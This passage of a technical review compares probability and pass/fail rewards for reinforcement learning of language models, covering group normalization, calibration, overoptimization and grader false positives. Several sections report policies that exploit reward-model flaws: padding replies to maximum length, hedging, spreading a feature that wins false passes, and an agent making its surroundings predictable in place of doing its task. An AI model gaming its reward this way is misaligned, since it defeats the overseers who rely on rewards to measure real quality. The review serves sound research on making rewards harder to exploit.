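Probability rewards avoid this loss of signal, because eight passing answers rarely receive exactly the same score. However, group normalization gives the differences between scores the same weight whether they are large or tiny. Suppose a reward model gives seven answers 0.990 and the eighth 0.995. The standard deviation is 0.00165, so the eighth answer gets an advantage of +2.65 and the others get −0.38. One passing answer among seven failures would get the same advantages. Implementations usually add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing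 by zero, but the 0.0001 in ReMaRk would only reduce the 2.65 to about 2.5.

The update is far too large even if both probabilities are exactly right. With labels as rewards, in 93% of groups all eight answers would be labeled good and none would get any advantage. Averaged over all possible labels, the eighth answer's normalized advantage would be about 0.013, roughly 200 times smaller than 2.65. The equality between labels and probabilities from the start of this section therefore does not hold when each group is scaled separately.

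Verdicts limit this effect. If eight verdicts aren't all the same, their standard deviation is between 0.33 and 0.5, so normalization multiplies the differences between them by two to three. In the example above, it multiplies the difference between two probabilities by about 600. Li, Jiang and colleagues proved a general version of this contrast, in which normalization can give one reply out of *n* the same weight as all *n* replies together. In one of their runs, rewarding the share of replies under group normalization made the policy diverge after about 850 steps. Another model trained without trouble on the same reward with an added control on list length, so they treat the bound as a worst case.

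The amplification does most harm when small differences in score are mostly errors. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) treats each reward as the answer's true quality plus random noise, so the variance of the rewards within a group is the variance of the true quality plus the variance of the noise. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.02 and the true quality has a standard deviation of 0.2, noise makes up 1% of the variance in the advantages. If the policy's answers become so similar that the standard deviation of their quality falls to 0.005, noise makes up 94%, and the updates are as large as before.

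They tested this by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 user prompts, with the raw scores of a Bradley–Terry reward model as rewards. One run used standard group normalization and the other only subtracted the mean:

| Measure | With division | Without division |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, win rate adjusted for length | 48.7% | 52.6% |
| ArenaHard v2.0 creative writing, win rate | 61.1% | 68.1% |
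| NoveltyBench, number of distinct answers | 2.08 | 2.28 |

Removing the division also improved most results when they added a reward for diversity. It made little difference in mathematics, where a program gave exact pass/fail rewards. This pattern fits their explanation, but they didn't measure the noise in the scores. The gains could have other causes, because removing the division also changes the overall size of the updates and gives more weight to prompts with widely varying scores.

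Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, demonstrated the problem more directly, in a setting without a learned reward model. The policy, Qwen3-4B, controlled an agent that performs household tasks in a text-based simulation. It earned 10 points for completing a task, plus a small reward for improving its predictions of what it would observe next. A coefficient of 0.1 was supposed to keep this extra reward minor. But when every attempt in a group fails, the extra reward supplies most of the remaining variation, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels the coefficient:

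0.1 × (score − mean) / (0.1 × standard deviation) = (score − mean) / standard deviation.

The average success rate over the last six checks was 1.0%, compared with 49.5% without the extra reward. The agent had learned to make its surroundings predictable instead of doing the task. Coefficients of 0.03 and 0.01 led to the same collapse. When Wang removed only the division, the success rate was 51.6%, about the same as the 52.6% in a run without either the division or the extra reward.

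Part of this failure came from a reward that the agent could exploit. To isolate the effect of amplification, Wang replaced the prediction reward with random rewards of the same variance, which the agent couldn't influence. The success rate fell to 23.4%, so amplified noise was harmful by itself but didn't cause a complete collapse. Most of these comparisons used one run per setting.

Dividing by the standard deviation helps when small differences are real and would otherwise produce very small updates. In the film experiments, it improved the final results of a two-billion-parameter model by about 0.6 points with the share of replies as the reward and 0.7 points with the 0/1 reward, compared with using one scale for the whole batch.

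### Why the spread of the rewards matters

In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin and colleagues (2025) proved that if a reward model gives similar rewards to the answers a policy is likely to write, the expected reward changes very little as the policy's parameters change, so training by policy gradient is slow. This is true even if the reward model ranks every pair of answers correctly. A less accurate reward model that spreads its rewards more widely can produce faster improvement. The spread also depends on the policy, so a reward model that trains one policy well can be a poor choice for another.

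Thresholding often increases the spread of the rewards. For rewards between 0 and 1 with an average of *m*, the variance can't exceed *m*(1 − *m*), and only rewards of 0 or 1 reach that maximum. In the group of eight answers, the verdicts have a variance of 0.234 and the probabilities 0.106. Without division by the standard deviation, verdicts would therefore give larger updates on this prompt, but none on a prompt where every answer passes. Sampled verdicts also have a high variance, but Razin and colleagues' result concerns differences between answers, so the part of the variance that comes from chance doesn't speed up learning.

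Group normalization compensates for a small spread in rewards by rescaling every group to the same spread. This helps when a reward model is accurate but gives similar scores, but hurts when those scores differ only by noise. A developer could check which case applies by scoring each answer several times, or with slightly different judge prompts, and comparing the variation in each answer's score with the differences between answers.

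### What recalibration changes

Temperature scaling and Platt scaling normally preserve the order of the scores, so neither changes which answer best-of-N picks for one prompt. Isotonic regression can change the pick only by creating ties. Recalibration helped in Park and colleagues' experiments because they used the probability to decide how many answers to sample.

In reinforcement learning, recalibration changes how strongly each answer is reinforced. Group normalization cancels any adjustment that only adds a constant or multiplies by a positive constant, but temperature scaling stretches some parts of the probability range and compresses others. The table shows how temperature scaling affects the advantages of the eight answers. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged.

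| Answer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 2 | +1.11 | +0.95 | +0.82 | +0.66 | −0.19 | −0.52 | −0.94 | −1.89 |
| Temperature 1 | +0.98 | +0.92 | +0.86 | +0.77 | −0.09 | −0.52 | −1.08 | −1.85 |
| Temperature 0.5 | +0.87 | +0.86 | +0.86 | +0.84 | +0.16 | −0.53 | −1.33 | −1.73 |
| Verdict at 0.5 | +0.77 | +0.77 | +0.77 | +0.77 | +0.77 | −1.29 | −1.29 | −1.29 |

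A temperature of 2 doubles the difference between answers 1 and 4, while a temperature of 0.5 nearly eliminates it. At 0.5, answer 5 changes from slightly discouraged to slightly encouraged. As the temperature approaches zero, every probability above 0.5 approaches 1 and every probability below 0.5 approaches 0, so the verdict reward is the limiting case. An overconfident reward model therefore behaves partly like a verdict reward even if the developer uses its probabilities. Recalibrating it would restore distinctions between the better answers, including any distinctions that are only noise.

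### Trials of graded and binary rewards

Su and colleagues compared sampled verdicts with the probabilities behind them, using the same judges for both. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions from each of two datasets, one of school mathematics and one of college exams in many subjects. The judge was either their own small reward model (7B) or the larger model that had labelled its training data (72B), and they repeated the comparison with three policy-gradient algorithms:

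| Algorithm | Judge | Many subjects: sampled verdict | Many subjects: probability | Mathematics: sampled verdict | Mathematics: probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 7B | 27.3% | 31.2% | 62.5% | 62.2% |
| REINFORCE | 72B | 26.6% | 30.3% | 62.7% | 62.3% |
| REINFORCE++ | 7B | 29.1% | 29.0% | 62.0% | 61.3% |
| REINFORCE++ | 72B | 30.3% | 28.8% | 61.6% | 61.2% |
| RLOO | 7B | 28.1% | 30.0% | 63.0% | 62.9% |
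| RLOO | 72B | 28.4% | 30.6% | 61.6% | 62.4% |

This is close to a direct test of the variance argument. The two rewards have the same expected value, and Su and colleagues normalize over the whole batch, so the scale depends very little on any one prompt. The near-ties in mathematics fit the argument if, as Su and colleagues suggest, the judge was almost certain about most of those answers, because sampling adds hardly any noise when probabilities are near 0 or 1. The judge was probably less certain about the other subjects, where the probability reward did clearly better under two algorithms.

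The REINFORCE++ results fit less well, since the probability reward tied with sampled verdicts under one judge and lost by 1.5 points under the other. With 6,000 test questions, sampling error alone gives the difference between two policies a standard error of about 0.8 points. Su and colleagues report no error bars, so the variation between training runs is unknown. It could be substantial, because sampled verdicts from one judge led to results between 26.6% and 30.3% under different algorithms. Averaged over the three algorithms, the probability reward was ahead by 1.9 points with the smaller judge and 1.5 with the larger one. This is moderate evidence for probabilities over sampled verdicts, but it is little evidence about how probabilities compare with thresholded verdicts, which have no sampling noise to remove.

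With RLOO and binary verdicts sampled from the smaller judge, accuracy across many subjects also rose with more data, from 30.8% after training on 20,000 questions to 35.0% after 100,000. At this level of accuracy, few groups would contain only passes.

A graded reward can also be much worse than a binary one. Su and colleagues tried two rules that needed no judge. The binary rule checked whether the reference answer appeared in the policy's answer, and the graded rule measured how many words the two had in common. With RLOO, accuracy in mathematics was 44.6% under the graded rule and 58.5% under the binary rule. Across many subjects, it was 16.6% under the graded rule and 26.3% under the binary rule. A correct answer with different or additional words had a low overlap score, so the extra detail in the graded reward reflected wording rather than correctness.

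Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026), in *Soft-SVeRL*, split each prompt's instructions into a checklist, asked a judge for a yes or no on each item, and used the share of items passed as the reward. The alternative was one verdict on the whole answer. They trained Command R7B, a seven-billion-parameter model, and tested it on IFEval, which has 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as a length limit or a forbidden word. The model scored 73.9% before this training.

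| Judge | One verdict | Share of checklist items |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 80.8% | 84.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85.6% | 85.0% |

The checklist helped with the weaker judge and made no clear difference with the stronger one. Averaging is one likely reason it helped. If a judge's errors on *K* items are independent, the variance of the share of items it passes is at most 1/(4*K*), compared with up to 1/4 for a single verdict. The individual questions were also easier. GPT-OSS-20B passed only 48% of the answers that met every instruction when it judged them whole, but it recognized 87% of the instructions that had been met when it judged each one separately. Part of that gap arose because a judge of whole answers may also reject one that follows the instructions but has poor content.

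However, a checklist gives partial credit to answers that fail. An answer that meets five of six requirements earns 0.83, while a strict check would give it 0. Dash and colleagues derived a condition under which the checklist's update is still guaranteed to be closer than a single verdict's, in mean squared error, to the update from a perfect strict check. With six items and the error rates of GPT-OSS-20B, the guarantee covers failing answers that meet at most two of the six. For failing answers that meet more, the checklist may still produce better updates, but this isn't guaranteed.

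The experiment changed the number of judgements, their difficulty and the use of partial credit all at once, so it can't show which caused the gain. The reward was also the share of criteria met, not a probability. With only 541 test prompts, even the gain of 3.4 points is less than twice its standard error. Still, the experiment suggests that a graded reward is more useful when a single verdict from the judge is unreliable.

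Verma recommends continuous rewards after running many small-scale experiments with rewards that a program could check. If wrong answers can receive different scores, the policy can learn which attempts came closer even when a whole group fails. Verma considers a pass/fail reward sufficient when the policy already solves a task some of the time, because its attempts then receive different rewards without partial credit. For continuous rewards, Verma prefers measures that closely match the goal, such as how well a predicted box overlaps an object in an image. Looser measures are riskier. When Verma trained a search agent, a reward for word overlap with the correct answer stayed at about 0.50 while the share of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8% to 19.9%.

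## Which reward is easier to exploit

A developer who tests calibration before training uses answers from the untrained policy. Training then makes high-scoring answers more common, both those that deserve their scores and those that the reward model overrates.

Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, gives an example with three possible answers to one prompt. The reward is 60% true quality and 40% a spurious feature that has nothing to do with quality:

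| | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the untrained policy's answers | 49% | 49% | 2% |
| True probability of being good | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Reward | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.64 |

Before training, 74% of the answers are good. The reward looks useful, because A is better than B and scores higher, while C is rare. Under a KL penalty of strength β, the best policy multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(reward/β) and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. As β approaches zero, the policy always gives answer C. The same formula shows what happens on the way there:

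| Strength of KL penalty | Average reward | Share of answer C | Good answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.552 | 2% | 74% |
| 0.1 | 0.594 | 4% | 82% |
| 0.04 | 0.617 | 6% | 86% |
| 0.01 | 0.625 | 23% | 78% |
| 0.005 | 0.634 | 69% | 55% |
| Close to 0 | 0.640 | 100% | 40% |

The average reward rises from row to row, but quality peaks at about 86% and then falls well below its starting point.

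These rewards aren't calibrated, but recalibration might not help. Suppose the developer corrects them to 0.90, 0.60 and 0.91. The expected calibration error is then 0.01, because C, which has the large error, makes up only 2% of the answers. If A and C share a bin, the developer sees an average score of 90% and a success rate of 88%. But C still has the highest score, so strong optimization ends with 40% good answers.

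Exact calibration would have prevented this. If A and C both scored 0.88, their combined average quality, each score would match the frequency of good answers and training would not favor C over A. In general, an update that depends only on the prompt and the score multiplies the probability of all equally scored answers to a prompt by the same factor, so the share of good answers at each score stays the same. A reward model that was exactly calibrated on every prompt would therefore stay calibrated under such updates.

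Real reward models are only roughly calibrated, and usually only when many prompts are pooled. Training also changes the mix of answers at each score, for example when a policy learns to write longer answers to everything. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of errors in automatic graders, cites a grader that accepted 32% of wrong answers from a weak model but 83% of those from a stronger one. That comparison involved two different models, but a single policy that improves during training could cause the same shift.

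### Disappointment after choosing the best

The highest of several estimates tends to be too high, even if each estimate is unbiased. Suppose eight answers each have a true quality of 0.7, and their scores contain independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest score will average 0.84, but the chosen answer's true quality is still 0.7.

Smith and Winkler (2006) proved in *The Optimizer's Curse* that if estimates are unbiased, the option with the highest estimate is on average worth no more than that estimate, and less if errors can lead to the wrong choice. This overestimation disappears if each estimate equals the expected true value given all the scores. In the example, that value is 0.7 for every answer. If the true qualities also varied with a standard deviation of 0.1, the correct estimate would move each score halfway towards the mean. The highest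 of eight raw scores would then average 0.90, while its corrected estimate would average 0.80, as would the chosen answer's true quality.

If all the scores contain errors of the same size, this correction keeps them in the same order, so it changes the developer's expectations but not the choice. The order can change if errors are larger for some answers than for others, because an unusual answer with a very uncertain score needs a larger correction than a familiar one with the same score.

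### Overoptimization during training

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model in place of human judgment and trained smaller reward models on its labels. When they trained policies against the smaller models, the large model's score first rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. Among the smaller models, the larger ones were less prone to this. A KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early.

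More recent work tries to update the reward model as the policy changes. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) argue that a fixed reward model's errors grow during training because the policy's answers drift away from the data the reward model was trained on. Retraining the whole reward model at each step would take too much computation, so they update only a small part of it. They also give the reward model access to the policy's internal state. On AlpacaEval 2, a test of chat answers, their method raised win rates by 5.2–8.0% compared with the same algorithm with a fixed reward model.

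The method needs no new labels. For each prompt, it trains the reward model to prefer the highest-scoring answer to the lowest-scoring one. If the reward model overrates the highest-scoring answer, this update reinforces the mistake. Win rates improved, which suggests that this wasn't the dominant effect, but only independent labels can show that an overrated answer is bad.

### The ceiling set by false positives

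With verdict rewards, by contrast, as the KL penalty approaches zero, the best policy gives only answers that pass, in their original proportions. In Gans's example, any threshold between 0.48 and 0.62 passes A and C, and the policy ends with 88% good answers, compared with 40% under the original rewards. A threshold between 0.62 and 0.64 passes only C, which again gives 40%.

Best-of-N has the same limit when it uses verdicts. Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, state it for a reward model that passes every good answer and a share α of the bad ones. If a share *p* of the policy's answers are good, then *p* of all its answers are good and pass, while (1 − *p*)α are bad and pass. With enough samples, at least one answer will almost certainly pass. The developer picks one of the passing answers at random, and the probability that it is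 good is

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)α).

If 30% of sampled answers are good and a thresholded verdict accepts all of them, the maximum chance of picking a good answer at random from those accepted is 0.90 at a false positive rate of 5% and 0.68 at 20%. Drawing more samples can't raise these limits. At the 20% rate, eight samples are enough to reach 99% of the limit.

If a reward model makes both kinds of error, false negatives lower the ceiling as well as slowing the approach to it. At a false positive rate of 20%, the ceiling drops from 0.68 to 0.56 when the model also fails 40% of the good answers. The odds of a good answer after selection are the original odds multiplied by the ratio of the share of good answers that pass to the share of bad ones that pass. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that false negatives only slow the approach to the ceiling, which is true if there are no false positives,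 because every answer that passes is then good.

The ratio is low for many process reward models. Agrawal and colleagues collected these results for single steps on the benchmark PRMBench:

| Model | Correct steps passed | Wrong steps passed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReasonEval-7B | 96% | 79% | 1.2 |
| Qwen-PRM-7B | 95% | 69% | 1.4 |
| ThinkPRM-7B | 83% | 49% | 1.7 |
| GPT-4o | 83% | 42% | 2.0 |
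| GenPRM-7B | 52% | 26% | 2.0 |

GenPRM-7B marks nearly half of the correct steps as wrong and has the lowest overall benchmark score of the five models. But its passes are as informative as those of GPT-4o, which has the highest score, so the overall score is a poor predictor of best-of-N performance.

Agrawal and colleagues trace the false positives partly to unbalanced training data. In PRM800K, a widely used dataset, 73% of the labelled steps are correct, although only 14% of the complete solutions are. They retrained process reward models to score a correct step above a wrong one when both followed the same earlier steps. Some of the steps treated as wrong came from later in the same solution, so they might be true but appeared too early. Retraining reduced the share of wrong steps that the models accepted from 69% to 47%.

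A probability reward avoids this ceiling because best-of-N picks the highest-scoring answer instead of a random one that passes. If the scores are calibrated for the eight answers scored from 0.97 to 0.05, a randomly chosen answer that passes a threshold of 0.5 is good 87% of the time, while the top answer is good 97% of the time. As N grows, however, the result depends on the share of good answers among the highest scores, which are rare in any test set. Gupta and Joshi cite a theoretical result that accuracy measured with a few samples per prompt can't predict how well a grader will perform in that range.

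### Errors that a policy can repeat

Random errors do less damage in reinforcement learning than in best-of-N. Suppose a grader passes each bad answer with probability α and fails each good one with probability *f*, whatever the answer looks like. Bad answers then earn α on average and good ones earn 1 − *f*, so the difference between them is

*J* = 1 − α − *f*.

If training subtracts a baseline but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, the average update points in the same direction as it would with a perfect grader and is *J* times as large. Random errors average out in training because it grades many similar answers, whereas best-of-N relies on a single verdict per answer.

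Policies can tolerate a lot of this noise, though the amount varies between models. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Lv and colleagues in which the rewards for 40% of the questions were reversed. Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH500, compared with 75.9% without the errors, but Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the rewards for 30% of the questions were reversed. False positives seem more harmful than false negatives. In a programming experiment by Rad and colleagues with *J* fixed at 0.3, the final score was 14.6 when most errors were false positives and 16.0 when most were false negatives, compared with 20.8 for a perfect grader.

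A repeatable false positive depends on some feature of the answer, such as its format or a particular word. Suppose a policy answers 30% of questions correctly, and 1% of its answers are bad ones with a feature that always makes them pass. The false positive rate is only 1.4%, and the formula above gives a ceiling of 0.97. But the formula holds only if the proportions among passing answers never change. The policy may learn to produce the feature on every question much more easily than it can learn to answer them all correctly. The ceiling then no longer applies, and the share of bad answers can approach 100%.

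Gupta and Joshi report that Egashira and colleagues tested this with arithmetic tasks and artificial grading errors. With an accurate grader, the policy answered 85.6% of the questions correctly on the first try. One repeatable false positive reduced this to 0.6%, and another held it at 64.3%. The damage depended on how often the policy produced the feature that triggered the false positive before training, and on how much extra reward that feature earned. A feature that earned a pass only half the time didn't spread.

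Natural errors can have the same effect. Gupta and Joshi report one experiment in which 94% of the policy's outputs became the same useless reply, and another in which five of ten training runs collapsed. In the second experiment, training the judge on known weaknesses reduced the average number of false positives per run from 655 to 42 and prevented the collapses. A new search still found inputs with false positive rates of 9–31%.

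A false positive is much less harmful if the policy can't produce the feature that triggers it. Incomplete tests for one set of programming problems raised the training reward by 8.4 points without affecting accuracy on new problems, and the errors didn't become more common over 800 steps. In another experiment, researchers built eight biases into a judge. Policies took between 68 and 478 steps to exploit six of them and never exploited the other two. A short trial without signs of hacking is therefore weak evidence that a reward is safe.

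Thresholding can make an error more repeatable. A type of bad answer that scores 0.55 always passes a threshold of 0.5, but it passes only 55% of the time if the verdict is sampled with that probability. A bias that earned too little reward to spread under sampled verdicts could therefore spread under thresholded ones.

### Paying for differences that don't matter

The usual argument for coarse rewards is that a continuous score also distinguishes between equally good answers. *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls this oversensitivity. When the prompt asked for the name of a 2019 Wimbledon winner, the reward model Skywork V1 gave −1.3 to Novak Djokovic, who won the men's singles, and −19.3 to Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles, although both answers are correct. A preference for famous players does little harm here, but a preference for a certain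 length or tone could do more, because a policy can satisfy it on every prompt.

A reward model's discriminative ability is the probability that it scores the better of two answers higher by more than a tolerance ε. Its specificity is the probability that it scores two equally good answers within ε of each other. Its oversensitivity is 1 minus its specificity.

Their main theorem assumes that answers are either good or bad, and that good ones score higher by an amount *s* on average. The errors are spread evenly between −*s*/2 and *s*/2, which is too little to put a bad answer above a good one. A threshold halfway between the two averages then classifies every answer correctly, so discriminative ability and specificity are both 1. For the raw scores, with ε measured as a fraction of *s*, the average of the two is

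½[(1 − ε²/2) + ε(2 − ε)] = ½ + ε − ¾ε².

This is never more than 5/6, which it reaches at ε = 2/3. The threshold therefore wins at any tolerance below 1.

But the theorem's assumption rules out false positives, which are the main danger of verdicts. The Wimbledon example violates that assumption. Jack Sock, who didn't win a title that year, scored −18.8, slightly higher than Farah, so no threshold separates all the correct answers from all the wrong ones.

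An appendix extends the result to normally distributed errors, which can put answers in the wrong order. The threshold still has the higher average, but this average is a questionable measure of a reward's usefulness. At zero tolerance, a reward model that ranks every good answer above every bad one, but never gives two answers the same score, gets 0.5. A model that gives every answer the same score also gets 0.5, even though it is useless for best-of-N and the first model is ideal.

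Suppose 30% of the answers are good, and good answers score higher on average than bad ones by two standard deviations of the error. The threshold gets 0.72 on the combined measure, and the raw scores get at most 0.68. However, if the policy writes 64 answers, the one with the highest raw score is good about 98% of the time, while a random answer that passes the threshold is good only 69% of the time. If errors were random, the raw scores would therefore be much better for choosing an answer. But Viswanathan and colleagues are concerned with errors that a policy can learn more easily than it can learn to give better answers. Their proofs don't model that learning, so the case for coarser rewards depends on their experiments.

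### Grouping similar scores

Viswanathan and colleagues recommend reward clustering rather than a single threshold. This method groups answers to the same prompt when their scores are too close to distinguish reliably. It runs the reward model four times per answer, each time switching off a random 2% of the model's internal units, and uses the variation to estimate the uncertainty of each score. It then estimates the probability that two scores differ by less than a chosen amount. Answers share a group only if this probability is high enough for every pair in the group. The lowest-scoring group gets the lowest whole-number reward, and each higher group gets one more than the group below it.

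Suppose the eight answers scored from 0.97 to 0.05 each have an uncertainty of 0.02. Suppose also that two answers share a cluster if their scores have an 80% chance of differing by less than 0.1. The top four form one cluster and the others stay separate, so the rewards are 4, 4, 4, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0. After group normalization, the answer scored 0.62 gets an advantage of +0.17, compared with +0.77 under a threshold of 0.5 and −0.09 under the original probabilities. Clustering removes the differences between the top four but still ranks the uncertain answer below them.

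They compared clustering with a plain threshold, set at the median score for each prompt, on RewardBench 2 prompts that have several correct answers. Two scores counted as equal if they differed by less than 10% of the spread.

| Reward model | Discriminative ability: raw | Median threshold | Clusters | Specificity: raw | Median threshold | Clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 99% | 68% | 97% | 42% | 60% | 53% |
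| Skywork V2 | 98% | 67% | 96% | 45% | 60% | 50% |
| GRM | 97% | 67% | 83% | 41% | 59% | 79% |
| ArmoRM | 93% | 66% | 85% | 35% | 59% | 56% |

The median threshold had the lowest average of the two measures for every reward model, lower even than the raw scores. Like the median cut-off for image generators, it passes about half of the answers regardless of how many are good. Another threshold could do much better, so this result is mainly evidence against using the median. Viswanathan and colleagues report no training run that used the median threshold.

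Clustering had the highest average in every case, but it lost some of the ranking. The original GRM scores put all the correct answers above all the wrong ones on 83% of prompts, while the clustered scores did so on only 35%. Clustering never reverses the order of the groups' average scores, so most of the failures must be ties between correct and wrong answers or errors already present in the original scores.

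### Training with coarser rewards

Viswanathan and colleagues tested whether clustering prevents hacking by building reward models with a known flaw. The models were meant mainly to reward following precise instructions, such as a required format. The researchers used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write answers that followed or broke such instructions, in either confident or hedged language. Most of the training pairs compared a correct answer with an incorrect one in the same style. The rest compared two equally correct answers and marked the hedged one as better. These misleading pairs made up 10% of the data for one reward model and 20% for another.

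Policies trained on the raw scores first became better at following instructions, then got worse. With 20% misleading pairs, they also used far more hedging words. On one riddle, the policy's answer after 112 steps contained "possibly" in almost every sentence. The policy trained on clustered rewards hedged only a little more than before and kept its ability to follow instructions. Its answer to the riddle was sensible after 64 steps and didn't change after that.

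This is probably because hedging added a small amount to the score, which doesn't increase the reward if it is too small to move an answer into a higher group. Limiting extreme scores, another simple change to the reward, worked well with 10% misleading pairs but failed badly with 20%. A method that stops a weak bias may therefore do nothing against a stronger one, and this could be true of clustering too.

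The next experiment used four existing reward models. The same Llama model trained on 60,000 prompts, half of them tasks in mathematics or precise instructions and half ordinary conversations. With three tests and two strengths of KL penalty, this gave 24 comparisons between raw and clustered rewards, each with three runs per method. Viswanathan and colleagues count 10 significant improvements, 14 cases with no clear difference and no significant losses. The results on MATH, a set of competition problems, show why this count is too favourable:

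| Reward model | Weak KL penalty: raw | Weak KL penalty: clusters | Strong KL penalty: raw | Strong KL penalty: clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 48.0 ± 1.3 | 49.6 ± 0.5 | 51.9 ± 0.3 | 52.6 ± 0.4 |
| Skywork V2 | 50.1 ± 1.6 | 47.8 ± 1.5 | 51.6 ± 0.8 | 33.4 ± 28.3 |
| GRM | 39.5 ± 0.9 | 45.9 ± 1.4 | 48.5 ± 0.3 | 49.0 ± 0.5 |
| ArmoRM | 19.1 ± 27.0 | 38.0 ± 2.3 | 20.8 ± 16.8 | 45.1 ± 1.5 |

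The ranges are standard deviations across the three runs. With Skywork V2 and the strong penalty, clustering reduced average accuracy from 51.6% to 33.4%. One run had collapsed, and two runs near 50% with one near 1% would produce these figures. Because a collapse also greatly increases the standard deviation, the comparison counts as "no clear difference". This criterion therefore misses occasional collapses, which are among the most important results to detect. Viswanathan and colleagues note that raw rewards sometimes led to the same failure, in which the policy answered the worked examples in the prompt instead of the question.

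Clustering helped most with GRM and ArmoRM, whose raw scores had badly hurt the policy. Llama scored 47.2% before training. With ArmoRM, clustering raised its score after training from about 20% to 38% or 45%, still below that baseline. On this test, clustering mostly limited the harm from a poor reward model. With the two Skywork models it made little difference, apart from the collapsed run. All the runs also used group normalization, which amplifies small differences in raw scores, so some of the gain may have come from reducing noise.

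Clustering made training about 15% slower. Its settings came from only 13 handwritten prompts, and the experiments used one policy and one training algorithm. Viswanathan and colleagues also acknowledge that coarser rewards might slow learning and lower the best result a policy can reach.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) compare probabilities and verdicts more directly in *Echo-N1*. They trained a 32-billion-parameter model for emotional conversation, with a scalar reward model that estimated the probability that the policy's reply was better than a fixed reference reply. One run used this probability as the reward, and another used a binary version of it. The binary reward performed better and delayed hacking, but didn't eliminate it. They show this only as training curves and don't report repeated runs, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

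The reward model's main weakness was a preference for long replies, and the policy exploited it by writing up to the maximum length. A verdict plausibly slows this down because extra length adds no reward once a reply beats the reference. Comparing with a reference also helped by itself, delaying the start of hacking from about 3,000 samples to about 4,000.

Other results from the same project show that binary rewards can still be exploited. Zhang and colleagues also rewarded replies that a judge classified as human rather than machine-written. When they used leading general-purpose language models as judges, the reward kept rising while the policy produced strange text. They then trained two judges of their own. The one that saw only the reply was 90.8% accurate, but it led to severe reward hacking, in which the policy wrote natural-sounding replies that ignored the conversation. The one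 that also saw the conversation was 89.5% accurate and was the only judge they considered usable. Both gave binary rewards, and the information available to the judge mattered more here than its accuracy.

A graded reward was safer in one case, when training the judge of empathy itself. The binary version of the reward depended only on whether the judge chose the right reply. The graded version multiplied this by a score from 0 to 1 for the quality of the judge's reasoning. Under the binary version, the reward soon levelled off, performance on new examples declined, and the judge's reasoning became less sound. Under the graded version, the judge kept improving. But the graded version also added information about the reasoning, so the result doesn't compare a probability with its thresholded form.

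### When one false pass earns full reward

The main objection to verdicts is that a bad answer which barely passes earns as much as an excellent one. How much this matters depends on the policy's success rate and on how highly the reward model rates the bad answer. Suppose good answers score 0.9, ordinary bad answers score 0.2 and the threshold is 0.5. The policy then discovers a type of bad answer that the reward model overrates. The table shows how much more reward it earns than the policy's average answer:

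| Policy's success rate | Score of the overrated answer | Extra probability reward | Extra verdict reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.55 | +0.14 | +0.70 |
| 30% | 0.99 | +0.58 | +0.70 |
| 95% | 0.55 | −0.32 | +0.05 |
| 95% | 0.99 | +0.13 | +0.05 |

If the overrated answer scores 0.55, the probability reward is clearly safer. It gives the weak policy only a small incentive to produce such answers and the strong policy an incentive to avoid them, whereas the verdict reward gives both policies an incentive to produce them.

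If the overrated answer scores 0.99, the difference is smaller for the weak policy and reverses for the strong one. Under the probability reward, the bad answer earns more than a good one, so even a policy that was always right could increase its reward by getting worse. Under verdicts, a bad answer can never earn more than a good answer that passes. A policy whose good answers always pass therefore can't increase its reward by switching to bad ones, although its reward wouldn't fall if those passed too.

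This helps explain why the experiments seem to disagree. Coarser rewards helped when the reward model kept raising its score for more length or more hedging, because further increases no longer raised the reward. They offered little protection when a single feature was enough to pass, as in the arithmetic tasks and the test for human-sounding replies.

If a reward model scores a bad answer above a good one to the same prompt, any threshold that passes the good answer also passes the bad one. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens using 1,203 pairs of answers, each with a good answer and one with a specific flaw, such as unsupported authority or missing caveats. Most of the pairs answered legal and policy questions, and in those the two answers were nearly the same length.

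Across eight reward models, the good answer scored higher in 68–84% of the test pairs on average, but results were much worse for particular flaws. One model scored the good answer higher in only 21% of pairs when the bad one lacked necessary caveats. Larger models weren't always better, since one with 20 billion parameters did worse on average than one with 8 billion from another developer. Developers can't rely on thresholding to remove these flaws, though the pairs don't show how quickly a policy would find them, because a language model wrote many of the bad answers on instruction.

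Liu and colleagues instead changed the reward models' final layer. They compared the models' internal states for good and flawed answers, identified the directions associated with misjudging the flawed ones, and removed those directions from the score calculation. For the flaws they targeted, the good answer then outscored the flawed one 21 percentage points more often. Because this corrects how the models rank answers, it could help either kind of reward, but only against flaws the developer already has examples of.

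## Rewards that combine probabilities and thresholds

Verdict rewards remove the incentive to exploit small differences in score above the threshold, but they provide no training signal when every answer to a prompt gets the same verdict. Probability rewards still provide a signal in that case, but they also keep the incentive. Several designs try to provide the signal without the incentive.

### A checker sets the band, a reward model ranks within it

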